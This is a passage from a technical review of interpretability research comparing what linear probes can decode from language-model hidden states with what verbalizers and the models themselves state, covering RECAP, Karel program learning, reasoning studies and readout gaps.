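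Larger autoencoders have shown little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï got a similar result from paraphrasing. But these tests would probably miss a code like the one above, because a paraphrase of "at the market" still mentions a market.

Dingeto also audited a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Its explanations of web text had a score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold. The figure was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The audit measures dependence, not truth, so the other 98% of claims were not necessarily false. Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In one control, a topic was known to be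 in the hidden state, but a related test detected it only 28% of the time.

The general meaning of the explanation accounted for most of the score. Paraphrasing the explanation lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The hidden states seem to have held few accessible specifics. After correction for chance, probes on single hidden states recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. A verbalizer that sees only the hidden state can't reliably report details that are missing from it.

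Verbalizers also failed to report details that were present in the activations. In a second sandbox, with stories set in a marketplace, probes recovered some details 55–72% of the time, but verbalizers with standard training stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Random guessing would score 5–10%, depending on the detail. Dingeto calls the difference between probes and verbalizers a readout gap.

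### Adding heads to the target model

Dingeto's solution, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. It adds linear heads that predict chosen facts from a hidden state at one layer, and trains them together with the model:

L = L_LM + w L_heads

This loss has the same form as the one in the code experiment. L_heads penalises wrong predictions by the heads, and w is its weight. Afterwards, Dingeto freezes the target model and trains a new verbalizer and reconstructor on its hidden states.

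Dingeto measures decodability with fresh probes trained on the finished model, not with the heads. This mattered in a run with 512 target words, where the heads had to predict whether each word had occurred in the recent text. Most of the words were absent most of the time, so the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", but fresh probes showed that the words had not become decodable. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed the problem.

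In the sandbox, RECAP made the chosen details 100% decodable in all five runs and raised the next-token loss by only 0.001. New verbalizers then stated those details correctly nearly 100% of the time, and the private codes disappeared. For the story about Mia, the new explanation correctly mentioned the forest and the compass, and changing the name, place or object lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33. The explanation still got the ending wrong, as expected, because the ending came later in the story.

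The comparison is a fair test of decodability because the verbalizers had the same training with and without RECAP. Only the target model differed.

The improvement was smaller in Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto continued its training with added heads that predicted whether each of 64 common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Fresh probes then had an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for probes on a control model trained without the heads. Next-token loss was 0.010 higher with the heads, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

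With RECAP, 44–46% of the words that new verbalizers listed as present had actually occurred, depending on the training run, compared with 0–6% for the controls. In the main comparison, the RECAP verbalizer also found 29% of the words that were present, against 7% for the control, so its higher accuracy did not come simply from listing fewer words. A stronger verbalizer raised the accuracy of the listed words to 57% with RECAP and 15% without it.

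The gap between an AUC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 44% is smaller than it looks because the words are rare. On average, only about one of the 64 words had occurred in any given passage. A detector that found every present word but also wrongly reported 1% of the absent ones would make about 0.6 false reports per passage, so only about 60% of its reports would be true. Dingeto therefore compared the probe and the verbalizer at the same recall (the share of present words found). About 80% of the probe's reports were then correct, compared with 44–63% of the claims made by several versions of the verbalizer.

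Dingeto tried to close this gap by giving the verbalizer more capacity to take in the hidden state. The new version also had a head trained to predict which words had occurred from the verbalizer's own hidden state just before it began to write. The words could then be read from that state with a score of 0.79–0.81, but only 56–63% of the words the verbalizer wrote were correct. So the information had reached the verbalizer, but some of it was lost in writing. This part of the study is the most similar to the code experiment because the head was on the model that wrote the text. Here too, the head did not make the text more accurate.

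The probes can also check the verbalizer's individual claims by estimating whether a word it reported actually occurred. On Pythia, these estimates ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the control model. They remained useful when Dingeto edited explanations to include false claims that barely lowered the reconstruction score. For words that the heads had not been trained on, RECAP gave no advantage.

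### Training the verbalizer instead

Dingeto concludes that training the target model is better than training the verbalizer. On the released Qwen autoencoder, rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims left the proportion of grounded claims at about 2%. On Pythia, rewarding the verbalizer directly for true claims did not help either.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had more success with a similar reward in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained verbalizers for the open model Qwen3-8B on reconstruction for 500 rounds, then for 50 more with an additional reward from a judge model that scored claims against the text. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Qwen3-8B itself had not changed, so explanations can become more accurate without the hidden states they describe becoming more decodable.

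Bazzani and Mossing had to keep the reward brief because, when they applied it throughout training, the verbalizers made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement about Cornell University's Korean courses, the standard verbalizer named the wrong universities, while the one with constant supervision mentioned only a "likely university setting". More training on reconstruction alone could also make explanations less useful. After the first 100 rounds, the explanations became worse at conveying when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising.

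### Why decodability helped here

RECAP and the code experiment both added a loss on hidden states to next-token training, but explanations became more accurate only in RECAP. The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Code experiment | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| What the text should state | Properties of a program, such as its running time | Details of a story, or words from a passage |
| Which model writes it | The model trained for decodability | A separate verbalizer |
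| What that model sees | The program | One hidden state |
| What it learned to write | Explanations of other programs | True descriptions, followed by training on reconstruction |
| Hidden states given to the heads | Averaged over the explanation | A single position, at a middle layer |

The most likely explanation is the verbalizer's training, but this is an inference, because no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Dingeto's verbalizers were first trained on correct descriptions of the same kind of detail that the heads had made decodable, so using that information from the hidden state lowered their loss. In the code experiment, the explanations were mismatched, so using correct facts about the program would not have lowered the loss in this way.

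The verbalizer's restricted input probably matters too. It isn't given the story, so it can only guess at details it can't recover from the hidden state. RECAP removes that obstacle. The code model may never have had it, because it could attend to the whole program while it wrote.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. A sandbox description fills a fixed template with words from short lists, and the Pythia verbalizer only has to name words that appeared in the text. Working out a running time takes more than repeating something from the input. RECAP's near-perfect sandbox results may not carry over to explanations that involve this kind of work, especially since its accuracy was much lower on ordinary text.

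Training a verbalizer on RECAP hidden states paired with descriptions of the wrong stories could test the role of the training text. If correct descriptions are essential, the verbalizer should write fluent but false descriptions, even though probes can still recover every detail from the hidden states.

Dingeto calls a claim "faithful" if it is true of the hidden state and grounded in it. This is a looser standard than reflecting the computation behind an answer. RECAP's descriptions may explain little about the target model's behaviour by the stricter standard, because replacing the hidden state that held the chosen content barely changed what the model did. When Dingeto continued to train Pythia without the heads, most of the added decodability disappeared within 250 steps, so next-token prediction alone did not preserve it.

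## Whether decodability and output quality rise together

RECAP and the code experiment each compared two models, one trained with an added loss on its hidden states and one trained without it. Other researchers have tracked decodability and output quality within the same model, either over the course of training or as it works through a problem.

### Programs for a robot on a grid

Karel is a programming language for teaching beginners. Its programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a model with 350 million parameters to write Karel programs that used only five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

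Each of the 500,000 training examples had five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The model started from random weights and learned only by predicting the next token. It never saw the intermediate grids produced as the program ran. Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of grid pairs and counted a program as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

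About every 5% of the way through training, they saved the model's hidden states as it wrote programs. They averaged each token's hidden states over the layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They also ran the programs to find where the robot was at each step. Probes then predicted from the vectors which way the robot faced, how far it was from its starting position, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, so accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give a score of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7)^(1/3), or 79.6%.

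The labels for the probes come from the program the model wrote, even if it was wrong. A high score therefore means that what the program does can be decoded from the hidden states, but the program may not do what the grids specify.

Training went through three phases:

| Phase | Part of training | Correct programs | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First half | About 10% | High at times, but erratic |
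| Learning syntax | 50–75% | Rises from 10% to 25% | Falls to its lowest point |
| Learning semantics | Last quarter | Rises from 25% to over 90% | Rises steadily |

In the babbling phase, decodability was high but the output was poor. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program for every set of grids, which consisted of nine commands to pick up a marker. The robot never moves in this program, so its state is easy to predict.

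Jin and Rinard regressed the percentage of correct programs on probe accuracy for the second half of training. R², the share of variation in that percentage accounted for by a straight-line relationship with probe accuracy, was 0.904 for a linear probe, 0.886 for a small neural network with one hidden layer and 0.821 for a network with two.

### Changing what the commands mean

The hidden states might have contained only the starting grids and the commands so far. A probe could then have learned to run the program itself, so its accuracy would show little about what the model had computed.

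To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and hidden states but changed the meanings of the commands, then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. One version swapped left and right turns. The other changed all five commands, so that "move" turned the robot left and "turn right" moved it forward. If the hidden states encoded only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been about as easy for the probes to learn as the real ones.

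| Probe | Real meanings (%) | Turns swapped (%) | All changed (%) | R², real | R², turns swapped | R², all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 0.904 | 0.527 | 0.004 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.447 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.681 |

The percentages are probe accuracies at the end of training, and each R² is for the regression with correct programs over the second half of training. All three probes did best on the real meanings, so the hidden states seem to have contained more than a list of commands. Swapping the turns made less difference than changing every command. This makes sense because, without obstacles, swapping the turns only mirrors the robot's path, so a probe that can recover the real state can often work out the mirrored one.

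These labels still follow the order of the commands, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random labels. The test can therefore separate what the model represents from what a probe could compute by following the program.

### What a correlation over training shows

A high R² is weak evidence of a direct link between two quantities that both rise steadily. Jin and Rinard's p-values imply that each regression used nine snapshots of the model. If one quantity rose from 1 to 9 in steps of 1 over those snapshots, and another took the squares of those values, R² would be 0.95 whatever the quantities were. Training could likewise have raised probe accuracy and the number of correct programs separately.

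For both neural-network probes, accuracy on the wrong meanings, with the turns swapped, tracked the number of correct programs slightly better than accuracy on the real meanings did. An R² near 0.9 therefore doesn't show that the probed meanings are the ones the model needs for its task.

However, training did not raise the accuracy of every probe. Over the same nine snapshots, the linear probe's accuracy with all the meanings changed had almost no relationship with the number of correct programs (R² = 0.004). The probes' advantage in accuracy with the real meanings over the meanings with the turns swapped also grew as the programs improved, with an R² of 0.869 for the linear probe and just over 0.6 for the other two. This is better evidence of a connection, although the advantage itself rose during training.

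Better programs might also have made the probe's task easier. A correct program ends at the final grid shown in the prompt, so the robot's later positions are easier to guess when the program is correct. Jin and Rinard ran a test that helps rule this out. They replaced the final grids with empty ones and supplied the programs instead of letting the model write them. A linear probe for the robot's state after the commands so far scored 60.5%, compared with 64.4% in the original setting. Its accuracy still rose with the number of correct programs the model could write in the original task (R² = 0.838). But a probe for the robot's state with the turns swapped scored 59.8%, so this test hardly distinguished the real language from the swapped version.

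The timing is more persuasive than any of the R² values. The advantage of the real meanings over the swapped turns was close to zero in the babbling phase and became clearly positive only around the last quarter of training, when the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%. A simple upward drift in both quantities would not explain why they started rising together.

Still, this was a single training run. A stronger test would train many models and check whether those that represent the robot's state earlier also write correct programs earlier. Researchers could also compare changes between consecutive snapshots instead of levels. In the example with squares, the first quantity always rises by 1, so its changes would not predict those in the other. Jin and Rinard also did not edit the hidden states to see whether the programs changed, so they did not show that the model uses the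 robot's state when it writes.

### Later stages of training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by teaching it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning) or rewarding it for good outputs (reinforcement learning). This stage is called post-training. *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations* (2024) reports that decodability and output quality did not rise together during this stage. Probe accuracy stayed fairly stable after pretraining, while the models' own outputs improved markedly during fine-tuning, approaching the accuracy of the probes but not exceeding it. The paper suggests that decodability may limit what a model can express.

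Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, made a similar comparison with seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Two had only had pretraining (one of them with extra mathematics), two had standard post-training, and three had training aimed at long written reasoning. They used four sets of problems:

- ZebraPuzzle gives clues about people in a row of houses and asks who lives where.
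- MuseD asks what follows from a chain of statements such as "All S are Q".
- MATH contains school competition problems.
- HaluEval tests factual knowledge and needs little reasoning, so it served as a control.

One puzzle can support many questions, so an ordinary linear probe was not enough for these problems. Zhang and colleagues added a short query after the puzzle, such as "House 1" and "Alice" between special marker tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to predict whether Alice lives in House 1 from the last layer's hidden state at the final marker. Training also adjusted the vectors for the marker tokens and made a small change to the table of token vectors, but left the rest of the model unchanged. These adjustments make the method slightly more flexible than a strict probe.

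To argue that the classifier could not simply have learned the task by itself, they derived a limit on how well it could memorise random true/false labels:

expected training accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) × P / N)

P is the number of bits that the trained parts can store, and N is the number of training examples. On the hardest true/false ZebraPuzzles, the pretrained model had a probe accuracy of 60.25%. With 20,000 training examples, the limit falls below that accuracy only if P is less than about 600 bits. The formula is not very reassuring here because the classifier alone has thousands of weights.

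The comparison with a randomly initialised network is better evidence. That network scored 52.20% on the same puzzles, where guessing would score 50%. On multiple-choice MuseD, however, it scored 57.24% on the easiest problems, where guessing would score 25%. Some surface feature of those problems probably gives away part of the answer.

The next table shows the largest improvement over the base model by any of the other six models. "Answers" is the share of questions the model answered correctly after writing out its reasoning. "Probe" is the classifier's accuracy before the model had written anything.

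| Problems | Gain in probe accuracy (points) | Gain in answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraPuzzle, hard, true/false | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| ZebraPuzzle, hard, multiple choice | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| MuseD, hard, true/false | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MATH, true/false | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, two choices | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, true/false | 2.42 | 10.81 |

In all 16 versions of the problems, the gain in probe accuracy was less than a quarter of the gain in answer accuracy. The results were similar for four Llama models with eight billion parameters. In a smaller Qwen series, the ratio of the two gains reached 0.48 on easy ZebraPuzzles but was below 0.3 on the other problems.

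These ratios probably exaggerate how much reasoning improved without a matching rise in decodability. On the MATH questions with two choices, a gain of 54.25 points means the base model was right at most 45.75% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the required answer format. On easier versions of MuseD, the probe was already 100% accurate for the pretrained model, so its accuracy could not rise.

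The table also doesn't show how well probe accuracy predicts answer quality across the seven models, because the largest gains in each column may come from different models. The two measures agreed somewhat, since among the models trained for long reasoning, those that had learned from another model's responses did better on both than the one trained only by reinforcement learning. But the small changes in probe accuracy would have given little indication of how much the answers improved.

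On ZebraPuzzle and MATH, the strongest reasoning models answered more questions correctly than the probes did before reasoning began. Their written reasoning must therefore have added something that was not linearly decodable from the question alone.

### Before and after the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues then measured how probe accuracy changed within a single response. They trained probes on the hidden states after progressively longer portions of each written chain of reasoning, up to 5,120 tokens. Probe accuracy generally rose as the reasoning went on for the hard ZebraPuzzles and MATH, especially in models trained for long reasoning, but barely changed for HaluEval.

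They also checked whether the probe gave the correct label a higher probability on problems that the model went on to answer correctly. The AUC values below (0.5 is chance) are for a model with standard post-training (Instruct) and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 (R1Distill).

| Hard problems | Instruct, before reasoning | Instruct, after | R1Distill, before reasoning | R1Distill, after |
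|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseD, true/false | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| ZebraPuzzle, true/false | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| ZebraPuzzle, multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| MATH, true/false | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| MATH, two choices | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Decodability before the reasoning was a poor predictor of which answers would be right. (Probes trained specifically to predict a model's success are a different case.) Decodability after the reasoning was a much better predictor. The probabilities from before and after were only weakly related (r² no higher than 0.10), so the models were not simply putting into words an answer that was already decodable.

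The change might have come from the content of the reasoning or from the extra computation of processing more tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the Instruct model's reasoning with a row of dots of the same length, up to five repetitions of the problem, or reasoning about an unrelated decryption task. None of these improved probe accuracy. When they inserted another model's reasoning about the same problem, probe accuracy moved towards that model's level. Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 also raised probe accuracy in the base model, which had no post-training.

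These results suggest that good reasoning makes the correct answer decodable, rather than the other way round. If a chain of thought correctly deduces that Alice lives in House 1, the hidden states that follow can carry this answer because the model has just processed it. A probe that only recovers the written conclusion would give the correct label a high probability when the text was right and a low one when it was wrong. Its AUC would be 1, but reading the text would give the same information.

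The probes probably do more than recover the written conclusion, though, because probes applied after the reasoning were generally more accurate than the models' own answers. We still can't tell from the high AUC values how much information the hidden states contain beyond the text, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier given only the text.

Reasoning also tended to lower decodability in one case, MuseD. Probes were already over 90% accurate at the start of a response, and their accuracy fell most in the strong reasoning models. Yet post-training had raised the share of correct answers on hard true/false MuseD problems by up to 20 points. Judged by probe accuracy during a response, the models would have seemed to be getting worse at a task they had learned to do better.

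### An instruction that helps one model and harms another

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in steps before it answers. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects small models that write code. They put the comment "Think step by step before implementing" before each programming problem and compared the results with those from the problem alone. They also trained probes at every layer to tell which prompt the model had received.

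They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The instruction-tuned versions were further trained to follow requests. In all four models, probes recognised the prompt type with over 90% accuracy within the first few layers and soon reached 100%. The effect on the code was very different. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

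| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, base | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |

Both changes for Qwen were statistically significant, and neither change for DeepSeek was. Since decodability was almost perfect in every model, it could not have predicted where the prompt would help.

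However, the probes had a very easy task, because the two prompts differed by a visible line of text and the probes only had to detect whether it was there. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the models recognised a formatting pattern rather than an instruction to reason. This is a weaker test than the Karel or ZebraPuzzle tests, where the probes had to recover facts that the input did not state. It shows only that models can represent the same instruction and respond to it in opposite ways.

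Part of the harm came from the length limit. The step-by-step prompt made the instruction-tuned Qwen model write 112 more tokens on average, and 9.1% of its responses reached the 512-token limit without a complete program, compared with 1.2% for the direct prompt. All of those responses failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that the limit accounts for about a third of the drop, with the rest coming from worse code within the limit.

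The reversal also disappeared in larger models. With the step-by-step prompt, the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost 0.6 points and the one with 14 billion gained 2.4. Neither change was significant. The benefit for the base models grew with size, to 28.7 points at 14 billion parameters.

In the same study, probes for a more useful property performed much worse. Ghoshal and colleagues trained a small network on an early layer's hidden states to choose the best of twelve prompts for each problem. They compared it with the direct prompt and with an ideal selector that picks a working prompt whenever there is one. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the network closed at most 30% of the gap between the direct prompt and the ideal selector, and in three cases it did worse than the direct prompt.

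### The answer just before the model writes it

A probe for the final answer may succeed because the model is about to write that answer. Han and colleagues examined how this affects probes during reasoning. In their puzzle experiment, probes recovered the wrong candidate that Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention far better than the answer it would eventually give. They also measured how the final answer became decodable as the model approached the point in its conclusion where it first wrote that answer:

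| Position | Probe accuracy for the final answer (%) |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8 |
| Halfway through the rationale | 18.1 |
| 16 tokens before writing the answer | 18.2 |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3 |
| 1 token before | 85.7 |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9 |

Guessing would score about 18%. The model answered 98.7% of the puzzles correctly, and the table includes only those responses. Thus the final answer was undecodable for most of the rationale even when the model got it right. Probe accuracy rose sharply just before the answer, but output quality could not have risen with it, because every response in the table was correct. Someone who saw only that rise might have concluded that the model had just decided on an answer.

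To check the probe's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the hidden states just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. Adding a tenth of the full signal raised accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe was therefore sensitive to answers encoded this way, but the model might encode its answers differently.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Its probes recovered the next candidate 86.7% of the time and the final answer 24.0% of the time, not far above the 19.2% expected from guessing. In Qwen3.5-4B, the gap between the two targets also appeared at earlier layers, so it was not limited to the last layer, where the hidden state has to determine the next token.

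Han and colleagues tried to test whether the model used either signal. They copied the hidden state from just before the model mentioned one candidate to a point just before it mentioned another. The next mention changed to the first candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when they copied from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The experiment was exploratory, and some effect on the next mention was almost inevitable because the copied state contains what the model needs to write the next token. They had earlier tried to steer the final answer directly, but none of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from that attempt.

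The final answer is sometimes easier to decode. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with a probe that could use all the hidden states up to a given point. They measured accuracy relative to always choosing the most common letter. At one middle layer, the probe beat this baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next option the model would mention. The probe also beat the baseline for the final answer by 40.2 points at positions before the model had referred to any option.

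The model, questions, probe and positions all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the questions separately, but some of the new probes for the next candidate failed to train properly on the puzzles, so the comparison was incomplete.

Jin and Rinard's experiment gave modest evidence that information about text further ahead could be decoded from the model. At the end of training, their largest probe scored 77.3% on the robot's state two commands later, while a baseline given the current state and predicting no change scored 75.6%. The smaller probes scored below the baseline.

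A final answer that can be decoded early may still be wrong. On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. This is expected of a successful probe, because Han and colleagues trained it to predict the model's answer. High accuracy on that task means that the model's output is predictable, whether or not the answer is correct. It can't be compared directly with the accuracy of the probes in the ZebraPuzzle and MATH experiments, whose target was the correct answer.

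## What probes read and models fail to state

In an experiment on MMLU, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Other researchers train a probe to predict the correct answer, then ask the unchanged model the same question and compare the two scores. The difference is a readout gap. Dingeto measured this gap between probes and a separate verbalizer.

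Five studies allow this comparison. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, asked models how two shapes in an engineering drawing are related. *Structured but Silent* asked what an AI assistant would need to do to fulfil requests that people might make. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* tested whether models can repeat a value from earlier in the prompt. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used addition problems. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models transcripts of groups of AI agents failing at a task and asked which step caused the failure.

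| Task | Models | Probe accuracy | Output accuracy | How the researchers asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two shapes | Eight, 0.5–9 billion parameters | 0.683–0.725 (F1) | 0.028–0.344 (F1) | Choice among eight labels, no examples |
| What a request requires | Four, 7–9 billion | 92.5–94.8% | 54.4–69.5% | Definitions and four examples |
| Value from earlier in the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | 73.9% of selected errors | 0% by selection (20.0% of all trials) | Unfinished line to complete |
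| First digit of a sum | Gemma 2 2B | Over 90% | 50% by selection | Two example sums |
| Failing step, short transcripts | Seven, 0.5–7 billion | 36.5–47.6% | 11.1–23.8% | Best of three prompting methods |
| Failing step, long transcripts | The same seven | 17.9–28.6% | 3.6–17.9% | Best of three prompting methods |

The probes did better in every row, but the sizes of the gaps can't be compared between rows. In two rows, the researchers chose test examples according to whether the model got them right. The failing-step percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. Larger commercial models also did better at finding the failing step without any probe. When Zheng and colleagues asked them directly, GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of the short transcripts and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones.

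### Relations between shapes

Computer-aided design programs let engineers fix relations between shapes, such as requiring two lines to stay parallel. Liang and colleagues took drawings from a public collection and listed the shapes as text, with their coordinates and other numbers but without the recorded relations. For each pair of shapes, the model chose among Coincident, Parallel, Perpendicular, Tangent, Equal, Midpoint, Concentric and NoConstraint. The probe was a linear classifier given the averaged hidden states of the two shapes.

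The scores are macro-F1, which averages the following quantity over the eight labels:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of pairs with that label that the model labels correctly. Random guessing gives an average F1 of 0.125. A model that gives every pair the same label has P = 0.125 and R = 1 for that label, so its F1 is 0.22 for that label and 0 for the other seven, which averages to 0.028. Mistral-7B got this score because it answered Coincident 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 12.5%, the same as random guessing, while the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right on about 40% of pairs.

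Some of the gap comes from a preference for particular labels. Liang and colleagues measured these preferences with ten prompts that contained no geometry. Mistral-7B gave Coincident a probability of 0.33, and OLMo-3-7B gave NoConstraint 0.48. Calibration corrects for such preferences, usually by dividing each label's probability by its probability on the prompts without geometry. In an invented example, a model gives Coincident 0.40 and Parallel 0.30 for a pair of lines, and 0.33 and 0.15 when there is no geometry. The ratios are 1.2 and 2.0, so calibration changes the answer from Coincident to Parallel.

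Calibration raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still 0.345 to 0.562 below the probes' scores. Putting examples in the prompt helped less. Four examples raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.089 to 0.138, while calibration raised it to 0.259.

The probe scores also gave little indication of which models would answer well. They were all within 0.042 of each other, while the highest output score was twelve times the lowest. Across the eight models, the correlation between probe and output scores was 0.52, or 0.59 after calibration. With so few models, it would have to be about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual level.

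Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models with LoRA. This method keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W_new = W + BA

Here B had only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, so the correction contained far fewer numbers than W. Training on 400 labelled pairs raised the scores of the three models' answers from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. The predictions of probes trained on the same 400 pairs were slightly worse, scoring 0.611–0.627.

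This shows that the models can give the right labels in the required format after a little training. The original models may have already worked out the relations and lacked only a way to state them, but LoRA changed weights throughout the network, so the models may instead have learned to compute the relations better. A stricter test would keep the hidden states fixed and retrain only the output head. If that closed the gap, the relation must already have been linearly accessible in the hidden state just before the answer.

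### What a request requires

*Structured but Silent* gives each request three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. None of these is true of "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?", while all three are true of a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest.

For each label, the researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using 1,600 labelled requests. They tested the probes on 920 others and counted a prediction as correct only if all three labels were right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right 94.0% of the time and the model's own answers 68.0% of the time. The published figures give this breakdown:

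| | Model right (%) | Model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 64.4 | 29.6 |
| Probe wrong | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The probe was right and the model wrong on 29.6% of requests, about eight times as often as the reverse. But the model was right on 68.5% of the requests the probe got right, compared with 68.0% of all requests, so the probe's success on a given request barely helped predict the model's.

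Most of the gap came from one label, whether a request needs outside information, which the probe got right 97.3% of the time and the model 78.8%. On whether a request changes something in the world, the probe was right 99.2% of the time and the model 98.0%. This second label depends on the verb in the request, and the prompt stated the rule. "Find a hotel" changes nothing, even if the user intends to book one later. What counts as outside information is less obvious. A footballer's current club counts because it can change, although a model may well have an answer from its training data.

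The probe also seems to have used hidden states computed from the request alone, whereas the model answered from a prompt that included the definitions and four examples. If so, the comparison doesn't show that the correct labels were decodable from the hidden states that produced the wrong answer.

### A value from earlier in the prompt

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the probe and the output head used the same hidden states. The paper's main result is the 73.9% in the table. A prompt in the main task sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple", then KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each. It ends with an unfinished line for the value of KEY1, so the model's next token should be "apple". In a second task, the same key is set to three values in turn, and the model has to give the first.

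The paper separates two kinds of error. The model may produce something that isn't one of the roughly 50 candidate words, or it may name the wrong candidate. The researchers trained the probe to recover the right value on trials of the second kind, where the model gave the right type of answer. The table shows all four settings for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Length of each filler passage (tokens) | Model's accuracy, all trials (%) | Probe accuracy, wrong-candidate errors (%) |
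|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9 | 35.4 |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The 73.9% is the best of the four results, but all four are well above the 2% chance rate. In both tasks, longer filler made the value harder to decode and to state. So the model performed poorly partly because the information in the hidden state was weaker and partly because the model failed to use what was there.

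In the best setting, a probe halfway through the network recovered the value only 8.3% of the time. The value apparently became accessible at the answer position in the later layers, shortly before the model produced it. Patching experiments in three model families were consistent with this. Copying the output of late attention layers from a successful run restored the right answer, while late feed-forward layers pushed the model towards a wrong one.

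The model may also have scored the right value higher than its answers suggest. The paper reports that, in another run of the same setting, the right word scored 1.81 below the best wrong candidate. The wrong word would then be about six times as probable (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1), but the right one would still be far more likely than most of the other candidates. Someone with access to the full distribution could recover some of this information without a probe.

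Restating the correct values in the prompt every 128 tokens had a much larger effect than any of this would suggest. Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the two-key task with 1,024-token filler passages, so the model could do the task when the evidence was close to the question. But the researchers had to supply the right values, and they did not report results for control prompts that repeated the format with the wrong ones.

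### A trained probe against a prompted model

These comparisons are unfair mainly because the probe learns from labelled examples, while the model only receives a prompt. From training, the probe learns where the boundaries between labels lie, how often each label occurs and which features of the input usually go with it. The model has to infer all this from a few instructions.

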